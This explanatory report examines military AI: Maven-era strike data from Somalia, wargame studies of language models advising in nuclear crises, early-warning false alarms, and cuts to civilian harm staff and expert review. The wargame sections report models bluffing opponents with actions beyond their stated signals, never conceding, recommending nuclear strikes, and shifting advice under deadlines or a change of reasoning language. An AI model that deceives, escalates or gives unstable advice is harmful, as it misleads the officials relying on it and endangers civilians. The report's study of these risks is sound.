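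Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. One or two very deadly attacks could produce a difference of 19.

The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. The shares were one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, and one in five of 153, or about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. A study would need at least 600 or so strikes in each period to detect a difference of this size reliably.

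The rules for strikes changed during the same years. According to The Intercept (2020), in March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Africa Command, which runs US operations in the region, could then attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Bot Mutiny reports that the study acknowledges these other factors.

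The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Using only those nine months as the "before" period would hold the main rule change constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a review of 884 American and US-led air operations in four countries linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorizing strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept. The review used Airwars data and was backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism.

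### How reliable the Somalia counts are

Airwars collects local reports of casualties and grades them. Its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only reports that Airwars graded "fair" or that US forces confirmed. The new study's minimum counts total 104 for four years alone, more than the earlier minimum for the whole campaign, so the study must include weaker reports or ones that Airwars added later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a change in who collected reports may also have affected the later count.

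The military's own casualty counts would have been a poor substitute. In 2019, Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. The same day, Amnesty International published evidence that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting rules can also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

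### Did AI raise the harm?

The study does not show that Maven either reduced or increased civilian harm. Shabibi presents the finding as a lack of evidence for the claim by AI's advocates that it reduces such harm. The headline on the version in The Intercept, "When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose", is accurate about the timing but could easily lead readers to think AI was the cause.

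Dividing by the number of strikes does not give a fair measure of AI's effect either. Maven was partly meant to find more targets, so some of the additional strikes, and the deaths they caused, may be a result of the software, which deaths per strike would not show. Gaza presents a similar problem. People familiar with the Israeli military's practices told The Washington Post that it had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some argued that automation had enabled the change. If they are right, a study that adjusted for the looser limits would remove part of AI's effect. But the adjustment would be needed if the military would have loosened the limits anyway, because deaths caused by a human policy would otherwise be attributed to AI.

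Palantir responded to the study by saying that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but it gave no casualty data. Its response is mostly about the present platform, whereas the study covers early image recognition models, and Google was still a partner when Maven reached Somalia. The coverage of the study includes no response from the Pentagon.

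One can reasonably argue that AI could protect civilians. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposed this years before Minab, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* sets that hope against the view that technology cannot replace professional judgment. A program that compared each target with current maps and images might well have found the school. But the only public evidence of a benefit so far is such proposals and one anonymous person's remark about Palantir's new function. No published study shows that AI support has lowered civilian harm in an actual campaign.

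Measuring the effect would require a record of which strikes used AI, and the US military may not have one. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's technology chief said that Maven had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Centcom spokesperson first told reporters there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted this strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

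Newer data from Somalia will not fill the gap. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The US carried out 124 strikes there in 2025 and at least 58 more by late April 2026, which would otherwise make a larger sample than either period in the Airwars study.

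## AI advice in crises between states

The strikes in Minab and Somalia took place after leaders had decided to fight. AI can also advise a government earlier, while its leaders are still choosing whether to threaten a rival, attack or make concessions. Such advice is harder to check than a proposed target.

No evidence can settle in advance whether a rival will withdraw if threatened, because the rival will decide after hearing the threat. Such a prediction is harder to check than the identification of a command post, which a recent photograph may settle. It also has few precedents to draw on. Image software learns from thousands of labeled trucks, while nuclear powers have had only a handful of serious confrontations with each other, none of which ended in nuclear use. A leader's aims can also conflict, as when avoiding war could mean losing an ally's trust, and there is no agreed formula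 for weighing one against the other.

Feedback on advice given in a crisis can take decades. In October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favored an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Americans did not learn for certain until 1992 that Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion.

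### What an adviser would do

Elbaum and Panter write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that language models could summarize documents, predict an adversary's moves and draft recommended actions. In their example, a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says chatbots already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving them control of missile silos (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

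Staff can check an AI summary against the source documents if they have time to read them. They can ask for more options, although a short list still limits what the leader considers. Predictions are the hardest to review because the only real test is what the rival state does next.

Officials can also use a model to rehearse for a crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which an off-the-shelf AI system played the adversary against defense attachés from NATO countries in an Arctic crisis. Such practice is cheap and could expose gaps in a plan, but people who practice often against a model may learn how the model behaves instead of how the rival does.

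### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed public test of how language models handle a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

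In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and chose its actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

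The games recorded signals separately from actions, so bluffing could be measured. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Its mid-level actions went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time, and its high-level actions did so 60 percent of the time. This is deception of an opponent, which a government might want from an adviser. The games did not test whether a model would also mislead the leader it was advising.

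Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, including symbolic ones. No model took any of them in about 650 choices. The most conciliatory action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they never withdrew from ground they had held before the crisis.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use. Two of the actions above that level are threats, so the count may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, though news reports often describe it as nuclear use in 95 percent of games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed its less extreme choices to the top of the scale.

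Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game could also explain why the models never conceded. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see these results from turn to turn. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would cost them allies or invite new challengers. A person trying to win this game might never concede either. But the rules did not force every model to escalate. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models.

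Payne also measured how often the models correctly forecast their opponent's action in the games. Claude did so 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent and Gemini 51 percent. A forecast counted as correct if it was within 50 points of the actual action, which is a generous margin at the conventional end of the scale. A model that predicted border incursions (50 points) would have been counted as correct even if the opponent had launched an all-out conventional war (100 points).

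### What deadlines changed

Some scenarios had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns. Others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at that point won. The models' records against one another nearly reversed:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

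GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than the other models' when a game had a deadline. Its most extreme action in a game was typically to threaten cities, compared with moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

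The number of games is small, and if deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would still split this unevenly by chance about 6 percent of the time. The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. In one scenario with a deadline, the leader learned that the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike, and in another the leader learned that defeat would destroy the regime. The fairest comparison is probably a race for mineral deposits, which had a 15-turn deadline but no threat to the nation's survival. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there and used nuclear weapons, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but two games are too few to establish that.

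The deadlines in these games were part of the situation described to the model and did not reduce its computing time. A staff officer could introduce the same kind of deadline to a real AI adviser by typing "the ultimatum expires at midnight" into the prompt. A headquarters that had tested the model for a year in exercises without deadlines might expect cautious advice and then receive very different advice in an emergency. Like Gemini in the games, its staff would be relying on a record from calmer conditions, and they would have the least time to notice the change.

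The deadline also meant that nobody could retaliate after the last turn, so a final nuclear strike had no consequences within the game. In reality, the war continues after an ultimatum expires. As an easy precaution, staff could ask the model the same question without the deadline. If its recommendation changes, they can then decide whether the shortage of time justifies the difference.

### Asking the same question again

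In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a course of action to a named country, which is closer to an adviser's job. Of their 151 scenarios, 76 are crises, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

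In the crises, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options made up between 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of a model's responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of any model's responses, and Claude never recommended it.

The models often disagreed with themselves. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of crisis prompts, and for 24 percent the answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. A staff that asks once has an 80 percent chance of never seeing that recommendation. An official who wants to hear it and asks up to three times has about an even chance of success:

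1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

When a model's answers vary, whoever decides how often to ask it and which answer to print has a good deal of influence. Consistency alone does not make a model's advice safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crises, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The share of nuclear options also varied with the country the model advised, averaging 31 percent across the models for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since a good adviser should take into account states' different nuclear doctrines. Sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Payne saw a much larger change with deadlines, which the benchmark did not test.

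Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The fixed options also leave out much of what a diplomat would suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

The language a prompt is written in can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt presented the crisis as an academic game, said that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53 percent of English runs,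 13 percent of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs.

The language in which Sonnet reasoned seems to have affected its advice more than the language of the question did. Given an English prompt, Sonnet recommended launching 40 percent of the time when it had no instruction about which language to reason in, 93 percent when told to reason in English, and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English contained nothing about strategy, so few officers would think to test its effect before a crisis.

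All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. It recommended a launch in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs under every condition, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. Touchent's prompt guaranteed victory without retaliation, opponents in Payne's games could retaliate, and the benchmark had no game to win. A single figure for a model's "escalatory" tendency is therefore a poor guide to the advice it would give in another crisis.

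The goal people give the AI may explain part of the difference. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players found ways to end the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the players write their own moves.

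Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from the training data. Both explanations could be right, since a model might have learned mainly how to win a confrontation but try to win only when told to.

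### Reducing escalation with prompts and settings

Elbaum and Panter tested whether wording can also make a model less aggressive by adapting a wargame that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had published in 2024. In the original, five language models of that period each ran games in which eight imaginary nations acted over 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback.

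Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral-7B, because they expected it to escalate easily. They changed its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and in separate games they added short instructions. They scored each nation's actions from −2 for a peace move to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
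| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction was fewer than 50 words long. It also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in the ten unmodified games. Tension still rose over the 14 days, but the tension score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict language models in national security work.

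The result is encouraging, though it comes from one model and ten games per setting. If 50 words can halve a model's aggression, a different 50 could presumably increase it, so whoever writes the standing instructions is making policy. Lowering the temperature mainly makes answers more repeatable, including bad ones.

The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, which restraint can undermine. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game from December 2023 in which a human team and the model GPT-4 separately managed the same Taiwan Strait crisis on behalf of the United States. The humans threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly sought talks. The people playing China backed down against the human team but attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, in the game against GPT-4.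 This was a single game, and the "Chinese" players were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions, so we can't conclude from it that toughness works. But a government choosing an adviser would want to know how restraint affects its chances of achieving its aims, as well as how much it lowers an escalation score.

### Would human leaders follow the advice?

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Playing a leader also differs from advising, because a leader's choice takes effect at once, while an official can reject an adviser's suggestion, combine it with others or leave it out of the briefing. Newer models have since replaced those Payne tested and may not behave the same way.

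Human players do not always show restraint in wargames either. Rautenbach (2025) reports in *Play to prevent* that Proud Prophet, an American wargame with human players, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias toward action. The best comparison from 2024, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, tested language models and national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that the models' responses could be more aggressive and that they shifted with changes to the scenario.

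How often the advice changes a human decision is what matters for oversight. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises, and the officials it advises would not otherwise have made one. If they follow the recommendation one time in ten, the model adds a nuclear threat in 2 percent of crises, and if they follow it half the time, in 10 percent. The simulations offer rough and conflicting estimates of how often models recommend nuclear threats, but they don't measure how often officials would follow the advice.

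There is almost no evidence on how AI advice affects decisions in crises between states. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, observed that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. The experiments at West Point and Wharton measured how people respond to advice, but on aircraft shapes and puzzles that had right answers. No published experiment appears to have shown whether officials in a simulated crisis choose differently with a language model's advice than without it.

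In the Taiwan Strait game, GPT-4 recommended plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human team had not considered. The players said afterward that they would probably have considered such suggestions, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had made them. This is a benefit, but it also suggests that experienced people would accept much of what an AI proposed. GPT-4 also ignored some of the organizers' questions. Rautenbach proposes running many simplified wargames in which only some players receive AI advice, so that researchers can isolate its effect.

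### Nuclear warning and launch

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The ground radars had also detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

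Petrov barely met the conditions for effective review. He had a second source of information, a few minutes, enough knowledge of the system to doubt it, and the authority to report what he believed, but no power to launch anything.

False alarms are a problem even for very accurate systems because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000, that the system would detect it, and that it gives one false alarm every ten years. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

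0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.1 percent

If AI reduced false alarms a hundredfold, to one in a thousand years, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to only about 9 percent. But the officers on duty would probably never have seen an alarm before and might find it much harder to doubt. In a severe crisis that raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the improved system would be real about 91 percent of the time. Whether an alarm is likely to be real therefore depends on the political situation, which can change from one month to the next and which the officer has to judge.

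Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will give leaders more time to decide, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A mistake would be so serious that officers would have to check the system's output, which could use up the time saved. If software cut the first assessment from five minutes to one but officers then needed six minutes to verify it, leaders would have two minutes less than before. The check would take even longer if the system could not explain what it had detected.

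That argument depends on how the officers check. They would have to verify a human assessment too, and comparing a satellite report with data from a separate radar can be quick. American practice is to seek confirmation from both types of sensor. As with targeting data, the comparison would be less useful if software merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them.

Governments have made promises mainly about the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. It was the first time their countries had jointly said so, but the statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not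 officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

These commitments are valuable because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they don't cover the software that detects a launch, estimates the rival's intentions or drafts the president's options. If Petrov had passed on the alarm as real and Soviet leaders had ordered a retaliatory strike, people would still have controlled the decision throughout. Extending the commitments to warning systems would be difficult, because sensors need software to turn their signals into a picture, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect that software.

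## What happens to experienced staff

Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile alarm in 1983 partly because of things he knew that were not on his screen. Armed forces depend on this kind of knowledge when they ask experienced people to check a machine's advice, and they can lose it even while a person approves every strike.

### What experts add to a recommendation

Experienced analysts know how sources fail. One may remember that an informant was wrong about the last two buildings, or that a certain database goes years without an update. They also notice what is missing. A barracks normally has guards and vehicles, so an analyst may ask why nobody has seen either for a month. A software recommendation, however, may list only what the sensors detected. Software could learn to flag this absence, but only if somebody had taught it what to expect at a barracks.

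Legal and policy advisers bring knowledge from outside the intelligence file. According to War on the Rocks, under British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether the force "could" strike a target lawfully, and the policy adviser considers whether it "should". The lawyer applies established rules, such as the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage, while the policy adviser has no fixed rules and must judge how allies, the local population and the public at home would react.

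In the article's example of an enemy commander who is secretly in ceasefire talks, the lawyer and the policy adviser could disagree about whether to strike. The lawyer can approve the strike because the commander is responsible for scores of coalition deaths, analysts are sure of the identification, and the collateral damage estimate is within limits. The policy adviser would object that a strike would almost certainly end the talks. The target compound is also close to a site of great cultural significance, and allied governments would struggle to defend pictures of the strike.

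Suppose killing the commander would save 20 lives before a successor took over, and the talks have a 10 percent chance of ending the war early and saving 1,000. Holding fire then saves 100 lives on average, five times as many as striking. If the talks have only a 1 percent chance, holding fire saves 10, and the strike looks better. Software can do this calculation instantly, but somebody has to know that the talks exist and be able to judge their chances. The calculation also leaves out the cultural site and the strain on the coalition, which have no agreed value in lives.

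There is some evidence that expert checks matter in practice. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, their success rate rose. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so they don't prove that protecting civilians made missions more successful, but they are evidence against the idea that the two aims usually conflict.

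Experts can lose influence in four ways. Leaders can cut their posts, commanders can skip expert review, the experts' skills can fade, and junior staff may never do the work that would train them to take over.

### Cuts to civilian harm staff

The best-documented cuts are to the Pentagon's civilian harm specialists. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, set up their program after a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 killed an aid worker and nine relatives. ProPublica puts its staff at around 200, while Crootof counts about 166 hires. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the program is gone. The program's main hub, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica reports that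 US Central Command, which was down to one specialist, refilled "a handful" of its posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Former staff say that under the old system, specialists would have started mapping where Iranian civilians lived and moved, and updating the no-strike list, months before the war. Maps had marked the Minab building as a school since at least 2013, so the specialists would have had a fair chance of finding it.

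The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its evaluation of the program on May 13. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the program's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. Staff left, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. The inspector general found that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the end of September 2025, though the Joint Staff disputes this for one of them.

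Some of the problems began before the cuts. More than a dozen offices had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to name who was responsible for each task. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, wrote in Just Security that many of the findings match its own research on the program under the previous administration. But the center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept that the evaluation was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

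The inspector general did not name AI as a cause in any of the findings. Hegseth had made "lethality" his priority, and critics of the program argued that the laws of war already protect civilians and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Leaders at Central Command disagreed, telling Hegseth's staff in a memo that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to Defense One (2026). A command has an interest in keeping its staff, but little reason to defend people who hinder its operations.

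AI may make it easier to leave the posts empty. The center itself developed an AI assistant that, in an Army exercise, cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. Whether this makes up for 31 missing people depends on how much of their work the assistant can do. If assessments took half of the specialists' time, nine people with the assistant could do the work of 17 or 18:

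9 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 17.5

Nine people could match 40 only if assessments took up about 80 percent of the job. The specialists also trained staff, studied past mistakes and argued with planners, and the assistant does none of this work.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *DOD Civilians* that defense organizations may not have done the required analysis before reducing their civilian workforce in 2025. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no plan to assess how the cuts affected productivity, Defense One reports. Without that assessment, the Pentagon may never learn what effect the cuts had.

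### Reviews that commanders skip

Specialists who keep their posts have no influence if commanders don't consult them, and commanders reportedly didn't before the Minab strike. The nine people still at the center may not investigate that strike, according to The Intercept. A defense official said the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 Yemen campaign. An official also said that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. If so, restoring the 40 posts would not be enough, because the staff would still lack authority.

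The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the center complies with the law because it still has full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the center specific tasks.

Military lawyers have kept their formal role, but Hegseth fired the most senior ones a month after taking office. ProPublica reports that he has called military lawyers "roadblocks". Lower-ranking lawyers may now be more hesitant to object to a strike. The Army also stopped funding instructors for red teams, groups that argue against a plan from an opponent's or outsider's point of view. Staff in the civilian harm program had wanted red teams to help catch misidentified targets.

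These were political and budget decisions. AI contributes less directly to skipped review, through the number of decisions it produces. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, expect overloaded staff to improvise. Staff might approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI without following procedure, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. For instance, an officer who switches from detailed files to summaries clears the queue faster but may miss a fact that would have worried a lawyer.

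Hill and Gerras conclude that insisting on human approval will fail in high-intensity war, because people working at machine speed would lose whatever modest advantage they have in judgment. Their argument is persuasive for a ship facing dozens of incoming missiles, but much less so for strikes on most buildings. The Israeli order that approved every target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths bundled approvals in the way they describe, and commanders issued it as policy.

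### A profession already in decline

A commander who wants every target vetted needs people who can do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a moribund career field. According to The Decoder's account of the interview, the field had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and by 2017 Shanahan could barely find people to fill the roles.

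Counterterrorism probably gave targeting staff the wrong kind of practice for a war against a state. A drone crew might watch one suspect for weeks, but such a war requires current files on thousands of buildings. The shortage of experienced staff existed before Maven began in April 2017, so Maven can't have caused it. The shortage may have made the software more attractive.

This is one person's recollection, without staffing figures, and a founder of Maven has some reason to look for causes other than AI. But the inspector general's findings are consistent with it. Most US combatant commands had not recently carried out strikes and had less experienced staff. The personnel system also had no codes for people skilled in civilian harm work, which would make them hard to find quickly when a war began.

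### Do skills fade?

No published study appears to have measured whether targeting staff become worse at their jobs after working with AI. The best evidence on deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over, comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on live video of the bowel. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 experienced doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

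| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the software after its introduction, their detection rate was about a fifth lower than before. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. They may have searched less carefully once they were used to the software marking growths for them.

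Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The study covers 1,382 examinations in the later three months, 74 percent more than in the earlier three, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. The rate with AI was also below the original rate, though that smaller gap could be due to chance. If fading skill were the only change, the software would probably have made up for more of it.

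Research on airline pilots suggests that automation puts mental skills at more risk than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly still good, even among those who seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. Targeting consists almost entirely of this kind of mental work.

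The colonoscopy result applies best to analysts who search video for rare objects, since the task is similar. It is weaker evidence about lawyers or policy advisers, whose work depends more on argument and memory than on watching a screen. Analysts might also lose more skill than the doctors did before noticing, because no laboratory checks their findings within days. But officers often change jobs every few years, and some may move on before they have built up much skill to lose.

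### Training the next generation

Deskilling affects people who once knew how to do the job, but a junior analyst who starts with Maven may never learn how. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that in the Iran war, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. These figures come from a vendor, and they imply a much larger productivity gain than the fiftyfold one Sankar also mentioned. But if they are roughly right, one person working 12-hour days had about five minutes per target.

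Some of the planners in 2003 were presumably juniors learning the work. Copying coordinates between systems taught them little, but building a file from several sources and having a senior analyst reject it would have taught them what a bad file looks like. Smaller targeting teams offer fewer chances to learn this way, even if each remaining junior handles more targets.

Help with a task can get in the way of learning it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom used a chatbot during mathematics practice. Their practice grades were 48 percent higher than those of students without one, but they scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, raised practice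 grades by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm. Learning high school mathematics is very different from learning to read satellite images, but the result suggests that the harm depends on how an organization uses the tool.

Teaching officers about AI addresses only part of the problem. West Point made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, according to Defense One, and it is encouraging that cadets in the aircraft experiment seldom followed wrong advice. But graduates who understand how a classifier works may still not know what a command post looks like.

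A shortage of successors would also take years to appear. If a senior analyst needs ten years of experience and a headquarters stopped giving juniors the work they learn from in 2026, it could still promote people trained under the old system until the mid-2030s. There is no direct evidence of damage so far, but because of this delay, that is only weak evidence that training is fine.

### What officers say they trust

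One might expect officers who distrust AI to protect the experts who check it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

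Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

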